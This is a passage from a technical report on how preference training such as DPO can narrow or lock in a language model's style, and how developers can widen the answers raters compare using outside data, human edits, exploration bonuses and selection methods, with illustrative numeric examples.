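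A wrong score for a rare answer can also keep that answer rare. Suppose the model writes plain paragraphs once in a million answers, and raters actually prefer them to lists with headings by 1 point of reward. With β = 0.1 and a correct reward, one ideal update would raise the share of paragraphs to about 2%. If the updated model then became the reference policy, another round would make almost every answer a paragraph. If the reward had the wrong sign, as in the second round of the headings example, the first update would instead reduce the share to about one in 22 billion. The wrong score would affect almost no users at first, because paragraphs were already rare, but it would keep later users from getting the answers raters prefer.

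Later rounds can correct mistakes only about answers that later models write. The defense is therefore a good reason to collect most comparisons from the current model, but not all of them. Even a small set of answers from other sources could show whether raters want something the model doesn't produce.

### When raters' tastes also change

So far, this report has treated raters' actual preferences as fixed. But if people come to like the style they see most often, their preferences can move toward what models produce. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this possibility to the loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied, in which people pick among a model's outputs and the next model learns to reproduce the picks.

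Wei and colleagues describe each output by a list of numbers, φ(x), which could represent its tone or topic. Another list, w, represents users' current tastes. An output's reward is high when its features match those tastes:

r(x) = w · φ(x)

Users pick an output with probability proportional to exp(τ r(x)), where a larger τ means that they choose the better match more reliably. After each round, their tastes move a fraction b of the way toward the average features of the new model's outputs:

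w_next = (1 − b) w + b × (average φ of the new model's outputs)

A small example, again with invented numbers, shows how a model's starting style can change what users come to prefer. Suppose users initially like lists and paragraphs equally, 70% of the starting model's answers are lists, and users choose from many candidates. If their tastes never change, the share of lists stays at 70%. If their tastes move a tenth of the way toward the model's output in each round and τ = 5, the share rises to 96% after five rounds. If the starting model instead writes 30% lists, the share falls to 4%, even though users began with the same tastes.

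In the full model, Wei and colleagues prove that when all the training data comes from users' picks, the loop can settle on any given output, with the model producing nothing else and users' tastes matching it. Their lock-in theorem shows that an output with a large enough initial advantage will take over. The theorem assumes that tastes drift toward the model's output, so it doesn't show that a starting style would lock in when raters' preferences are fixed.

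The theorem also requires a very large initial advantage. If the outputs fall into completely distinct categories, one category must already make up more than 87.5% of the model's output, and users' tastes must already be close to it. The example with lists shows that smaller advantages can be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

However, Wei and colleagues prove that if the developer adds enough data from a fixed outside source to every round, the loop ends at the same point whatever model and preferences it starts with. In the example, if 90% of each training set came from a source with equal numbers of lists and paragraphs, the share of lists would settle at 50% whether the starting model wrote 70% lists or 30%.

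The proof requires far more outside data than this. Under the theorem's stated condition, users' picks can never make up more than a sixth of the training data, and at τ = 5 the limit is about one part in ten billion. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are conservative, and their experiments used much larger shares.

They tested the theory on image generators trained on CIFAR-10, the same set of small images that Ferbach and colleagues used. Simulated users picked 5,000 of 10,000 images in each of 20 rounds, with τ = 5. When the users initially preferred airplanes and all the training data came from their picks, airplanes rose from about 10% of the images to more than 95%. When they initially preferred cats, cats came to dominate instead. When 90% of the training data consisted of real images, evenly divided among the classes, the model's output stayed close to evenly divided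 in both cases.

These runs varied the users' initial tastes but not the starting model, so they don't test whether a starting style determines the result. Tastes also drifted slowly. At 1% per round, they could move at most 18% of the way toward the model's output in 20 rounds. Airplanes probably took over mainly because the simulated users preferred them from the beginning, so they would also have taken over if tastes had been fixed.

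Wei and colleagues also ran the loop with GPT-2 on news articles, using four topics as the features, and report that these experiments support the theory. This extends the results to the subject matter of text, but not to its style.

A single end point depends on the outside data, so it isn't necessarily the one people would have chosen. In another image experiment, Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. When half the training data was an even mix of real images, all four fell below that share. When only a third of the data was real images, but in a mix designed to protect those classes, all four stayed above it.

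These experiments involved no real users, so they can't show how people's tastes change. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that biased writing assistants can shift users' opinions, but tastes in style might respond differently. People might also grow tired of a style they see everywhere, as may have happened with "delve" and "nuanced" in Juzek and Ward's studies. The lock-in theorem doesn't cover tastes that move away from the model's output.

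Changing tastes would also complicate the tests for drift. If raters have come to like a model's style, they may choose it over human writing in a blind comparison, and the reward model will seem accurate. A developer could check for this by showing the same saved pairs to new raters every year. If the developer recruited similar people each time, a change in their choices would suggest that tastes had changed. Comparing people who use AI systems heavily with people who rarely do would help show whether using the models caused the change.

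## How developers can widen the range of answers raters compare

A model may seldom write a style that readers would choose. If that style is missing from the candidate answers, a developer can add new answers that use it. If common faults or near-duplicates skew the comparisons, the developer can select more carefully which answers raters compare. The developer can also change how the comparisons update the model, which can stop small advantages from accumulating over many rounds until one style dominates.

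### Human-written answers and human edits

The most direct way to show raters a missing style is to have a person write an answer in it. Raters can then see the style in the first round, even if the model would produce it only once in a billion draws. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that in an idealized version of DPO, an answer's probability stays the same if the answer never appears in the comparisons. In a real network, training on other answers can still change that probability, because all answers share the same parameters, but the change doesn't directly reflect raters' opinions of the missing answer.

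The clearest evidence that human text can change a model's style comes from fine-tuning on that text, as in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, not from preference pairs.

Editing a model's answer usually takes less work than writing a new one. For Llama 3, Meta's annotators could improve the answer they had chosen by editing it themselves or by asking the model to revise it. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited version first, the original choice second and the rejected answer third. Meta's account of Llama 3 doesn't isolate the effect of this step. An edit tends to keep the structure of the original, so an editor who corrects a fact in a bulleted list may keep the bullets.

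Automatically ranking the edited version first assumes that every change is an improvement, including changes that only reflect the editor's habits. A formula from Pan and colleagues shows how training could amplify those habits. If one source writes all the chosen answers and another independently writes the rejected ones, ideal DPO training gives

π_new(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [π_chosen(y) / π_rejected(y)]^(1/β)

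Suppose the reference policy writes the rejected answers, 60% of them as lists, and only 20% of the edited answers are lists. With β = 1, 20% of the new model's answers are lists, matching the edited answers. With β = 0.1, only about one in 40 million is. The example shows only the direction of the effect, because an edited answer isn't independent of its original and real training stops far short of the ideal.

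Having other raters compare the edited and original answers, without knowing which is which, is safer than assuming the edited ones are better. Without this check, a reward model may learn to recognize the editors' writing rather than what makes it better, as seems to have happened with human text in Xia and colleagues' story experiments.

Pan and colleagues also found that improving the chosen answers consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected answers made little difference. Developers with a limited editing budget may therefore gain more by improving answers that raters are already likely to choose.

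### Answers from other models

Other models can supply outside answers more cheaply than people can. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 60,000 prompts, includes answers from GPT-4, small open models, and others in between. But several models with the same habits add little range. Zhang and colleagues got more from a single model by asking it for answers that expressed different values. They have since used this method to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries, so it is practical on a large scale.

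Asking for variety can also lower quality. In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B for an answer and then repeatedly for a different one, until they had four. A reward model picked the best and worst for DPO. The trained model won 21.4% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, down from 24.4% before training. When the training answers came from ordinary sampling instead, it won 26.9% at temperature 1 and 26.2% at temperature 3.

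These results are compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, who tested whether a model could learn a particular value, not whether its answers were better overall. A set of candidate answers can reveal a preference that ordinary samples wouldn't, even if the answers are worse on average.

### Why the model's own answers are useful

Each outside answer takes the place of one of the model's own. Suppose a model often invents book titles. If raters compare two of its answers and reject the one with the invented title, training directly discourages the mistake. A pair from other models may not contain that mistake. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data (2024)* argues for training on the model's own (on-policy) answers and describes this as "mode-seeking", meaning it tends to concentrate probability on a few high-reward answers. This makes training efficient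 but could also narrow the model's range.

Later experiments found that the benefit depends on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds with every combination of on-policy candidates and outside candidates from UltraFeedback. The same automatic preference model labeled all the pairs. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 and average answer lengths in characters for two of the models:

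| Candidates in rounds 1 and 2 | Llama 3 8B wins | Llama 3 8B length | Zephyr 7B wins | Zephyr 7B length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.6% | 1,924 | 8.1% | 824 |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8% | 1,723 | 23.8% | 1,757 |
| Outside, then own | 40.6% | 2,094 | 33.3% | 2,575 |
| Own, then outside | 36.4% | 2,010 | about 22% | 1,656 |
| Own, then own | 44.5% | 2,473 | about 19% | 1,746 |

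Llama 3 improved most when it generated its own candidate answers in both rounds, while Zephyr improved most when it learned from outside answers first and its own second. The third model, Phi-2, stayed within two points of its starting win rate.

Sun and colleagues propose that a model needs varied candidate answers early in alignment and good ones later. Their results fit this account. The Llama 3 model had already been through Meta's preference training, while Zephyr had only been through supervised fine-tuning. But the models also differ in other ways, and an automatic judge graded the results.

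The benefit may also depend on the task. Li and Khashabi trained Llama 3.1 8B on either outside answers or its own, with the same algorithm and the same reward model to label them. Training on the model's own answers gave a win rate 5.7 points higher in mathematics and 7.0 points higher in coding. Outside answers did better by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 points in personal recommendations. Each category is only part of an 805-prompt benchmark, so the smaller differences could be noise. If they are real, outside answers help most on open-ended tasks where style probably matters most.

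Training on equal shares of outside and on-policy answers worked better than training on either alone. The model won 29.4% of comparisons overall with the mixture, 27.9% with outside answers and 27.3% with its own. For a second model, Tulu 3 8B, the win rates were 20.6% with the mixture, 14.2% with outside answers and 15.2% with its own. Li and Khashabi kept the number of training pairs the same, so the improvement didn't come from extra data. However, their on-policy answers all came from the model before DPO, so the experiment didn't test collecting new answers each round.

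How a developer pairs the answers may also matter. *AIR* (2025) compared several ways of choosing four pairs per prompt, using answers from Tulu 3 8B and from other models. The best method paired one of Tulu's answers with each of four answers from other models. Across the benchmarks, it beat pairs made only of other models' answers by 1.38 points and pairs made only of Tulu's answers by 2.56.

### How outside answers replace one style with another

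Outside data can strongly affect a model's style, as the answer lengths in Sun and colleagues' experiment show. At the start, Llama 3's answers were 1,100 characters longer than Zephyr's. After two rounds of training on the same outside answers, Llama 3's had become shorter and Zephyr's had more than doubled in length, leaving a gap of 34 characters. When each model wrote its own candidates instead, the gap after two rounds was still 727 characters.

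In this case, outside data almost completely removed the difference between the two starting lengths. It also made the answers of two models from different developers nearly the same length, which increased homogenization across models. No one asked readers which length they wanted, so the change may not have brought either model closer to it. Phi-2 was an exception, as its answers stayed much shorter under every procedure, perhaps because it learned so little.

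Human writers and editors have their own habits. If a developer hires everyone from one agency and gives them the same style guide, the agency's habits may replace the model's old ones. Hiring from several unrelated sources would make it easier to tell whether raters like a style or just like the better writers who use it.

Li and Khashabi improved their mixture further by keeping only the 40% of outside pairs with the highest total reward. However, such a filter could discard the missing styles a developer wants to find, because the reward model may give low scores to unfamiliar writing that people like. Removing only wrong or incoherent answers would be safer.

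### Exploration bonuses

A developer can also train the model to move away from its usual answers. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, add an exploration bonus to DPO. In each round, the current model writes one answer to a prompt and the starting model writes the other. A rater compares them, and the developer adds the pair to all the earlier ones. Training then minimizes

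DPO loss + α × Σ log π(z)

where the sum covers the starting model's answers, z. The second term gets smaller as the new model gives those answers less probability, so it pushes the model toward alternatives unless the comparisons favor the old answers. The number α sets the strength of the push. (It is unrelated to the α that measured how closely the reference policy followed the current model.)

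The method is meant to find answers missing from the comparisons. Xie and colleagues prove that without the bonus, on-policy DPO can fail even when only two answers are possible. If the starting model almost never writes the better one, the loop may not produce it until it has made more than ½e^(1/(8β)) comparisons. That is about 134,000 when β = 0.01 but only six when β = 0.05, and the theorem doesn't apply at β = 0.1, the value Meta used for Llama 3. The result therefore matters mainly when the penalty β is weak enough to let the model move far from where it started.

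With the bonus, the number of comparisons needed depends on how well the best possible sampling distribution could cover everything the model might learn to write, rather than on how well the starting model covers the best answers. The theorem assumes that the developer can find the model that minimizes the new loss, which is hard in general.

The practical evidence is weaker. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 29.4% with the bonus and 27.3% without it. Xie and colleagues warn that repeating the training with a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

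The bonus also doesn't distinguish a change in style from a change in wording. If the starting model writes lists, a reworded list counts as a new answer just as plain paragraphs do. A developer who already suspects that raters want plain paragraphs could learn more by asking the model for them.

### Choosing which answers raters compare

Having people compare answers costs much more than generating them. *Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts (2024)* proposes generating many answers to a prompt, then selecting a few good and varied ones for people to label. This can remove near-duplicates, which would otherwise give one kind of answer too much weight.

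However, choosing varied answers doesn't make the comparisons neutral. In the earlier example with plain prose, lists and rambling prose, raters preferred plain prose, but lists got the highest reward when rambling answers were common. If the developer shows raters one answer of each kind for every prompt and has them compare all three pairs, rambling answers make up a third of the candidates, however rare they were before selection, and lists get the highest reward again. The selection must therefore also remove poor answers, as this method tries to do. Qin and colleagues likewise exclude extreme outliers before they choose a varied set.

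Yang and colleagues collect preferences on the pairs of answers whose outcome the model predicts with the least certainty. The model writes eight answers to each prompt, which makes 28 possible pairs, and the developer selects the pair with the smallest predicted difference in reward. The developer then sends the annotator the half of the selected pairs, across all prompts, with the smallest differences. In tests with an automatic annotator, this method kept improving the model for three rounds, while the early gains from randomly chosen pairs later reversed. The method could direct comparisons toward an unfamiliar style only if one of the eight answers used that style.

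They also tested how to divide the labeling across rounds. With GPT-4 as the judge, a schedule that shrank from 15,000 prompts in the first round to 5,000 in the third gave a win rate of 13.5%, compared with 12.1% for the reverse. Equal rounds gave 13.1%, but did slightly better than the shrinking schedule when the automatic annotator was the judge. Labeling more prompts early may also help if the model's answers become less varied later, but this experiment didn't measure variety.

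Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, use selection to keep a model from concentrating on a few answers. Their method, DivPO, takes these steps for each prompt:

1. The model writes a pool of answers, and a reward model scores them.
2. The developer forms one group from the answers near the top score and another from those near the bottom.
3. The most unusual answer in the top group becomes the chosen answer, and the most typical answer in the bottom group becomes the rejected one.
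4. The developer trains on this pair with ordinary DPO.

A setting, ρ, controls how far each group extends from the highest or lowest score. An answer can count as unusual because the model gives it a low probability, because its words are rare in the pool, or because another model judges it different.

Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to invent people, each with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Before training, it used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. The number of different names, cities and occupations, as a share of valid answers, averaged 24.1% before training. With on-policy data, this share fell to 8.5% after DPO and rose to 54.1% after DivPO, with about the same quality score.

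The ordinary DPO result is further evidence that training can narrow the range of a model's answers even when the labels don't favor any of them. The chosen answers followed the required format and the rejected ones didn't, so the labels didn't depend on which name an answer gave. DivPO counteracted the narrowing by also rejecting valid answers for being common.

A second test asked for five keywords for a story. With ρ = 30%, the keywords were 74.6% more varied than after ordinary DPO, and the quality score was 6.4% lower. The method is useful when users want variety, but its pairs no longer reflect only which answer is better. In the test with invented people, no rater preferred a rare occupation to a common one. If a developer applied the method to layout, it could make an unusual layout common even though no one asked for it.

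DivPO also can't choose an answer that never enters the pool. Its measure of rare words might miss differences in layout, because a list and a paragraph can contain the same words.

### Limiting what builds up between rounds

Keeping the reference policy fixed limits how far repeated updates can move the model, but the model can still improve over several rounds. In Xie and colleagues' comparison runs without the bonus, the starting model remained the reference policy throughout, and the win rate rose from 9.1% to 23.3%, 23.7% and then 27.3%. In practice, one round may not bring a model all the way to the ideal result for its reference policy, so later rounds may still help.

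A developer can also keep older answers in the training data. Qin and colleagues preserved variety by doing this and also choosing a varied set for training. Theoretical work by Wei and colleagues on fixed outside data, and by Chen and colleagues on conditions for stability, gives reason to expect that a constant source of data can keep the training loop stable.

Developers can restart training from an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. They lose the changes made to the model since then but can keep the raters' comparisons. In Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments, restarting from the original model prevented most of the amplification.

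All three methods address the narrowing that builds up over training rounds, but they can't introduce a style that is missing from both the model and the data. They can also preserve the starting model's bad habits, because they pull later models back toward it. A developer could avoid this by first fine-tuning the starting model on more varied demonstrations and using the result as the fixed reference policy. Later rounds would still preserve an early style, but that style would be less narrow.

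### A worked example with four answers

The following allocation is an illustration, with invented numbers, and not a tested recipe. Suppose a developer's model writes lists for nearly every explanation, and the developer wants to know whether raters would prefer plain paragraphs. For each of 1,000 prompts, the developer prepares four answers:

- A and B are ordinary samples from the current model.
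- C comes from the same model with an instruction to use plain paragraphs.
- D is a version of B that a person has edited to make it more useful.

Raters who didn't edit any of the answers see them in pairs, in random order and without being told where they came from. Four answers make six pairs, so one choice per pair gives 6,000 comparisons in total.

| Pair | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A and B | Which of the model's usual answers raters prefer |
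| C and A, C and B | Whether raters prefer answers written with the instruction to use plain paragraphs |
| D and B | Whether the edits improved the answer |
| D and A | Whether the edited answer beats a separate ordinary answer |
| C and D | Whether raters prefer the new style or the edited version of the old one |

If C beats A in 60% of the 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 3 points, so raters probably do prefer C. If the current reward model predicts only a 40% win rate for C, it undervalues something that raters want and the model seldom writes. If C wins about half the time, raters may be indifferent, and the model could keep writing lists without making its answers worse for them.

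The developer would still need to check that the layout caused the difference, because the instruction might also make C shorter or less accurate. On a separate set of prompts, the developer could have the model rewrite A in plain paragraphs with the same content and have raters compare the two versions. Comparing D with B also shows what editors change. If editors often turn lists into paragraphs, and raters prefer those edits to ones that keep the list, that would be independent evidence of the same preference. Assigning editors at random would show whether the result depends on one person's style.

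The mixed set produces fewer ordinary on-policy comparisons, in which the model wrote both answers in its usual way. Four ordinary samples would provide six such pairs, while this set provides one. If the developer uses the mixed set for 10% of prompts and four ordinary samples for the rest, about 92% of the ordinary pairs remain.

The developer should keep at least some of the mixed sets out of training, because a reward model can't be tested independently on sets it was trained on. Several raters should also judge each of these sets, so that the developer can estimate each answer's win rate. This is feasible, since at least 10 people judged each of 2,582 candidate sets in Zhang and colleagues' dataset.

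In later rounds, the developer could use the saved answers to test the reward model for drift, as described earlier. The developer could also sample new answers to the same prompts without the instruction, to check whether the model had started to write plain paragraphs on its own.
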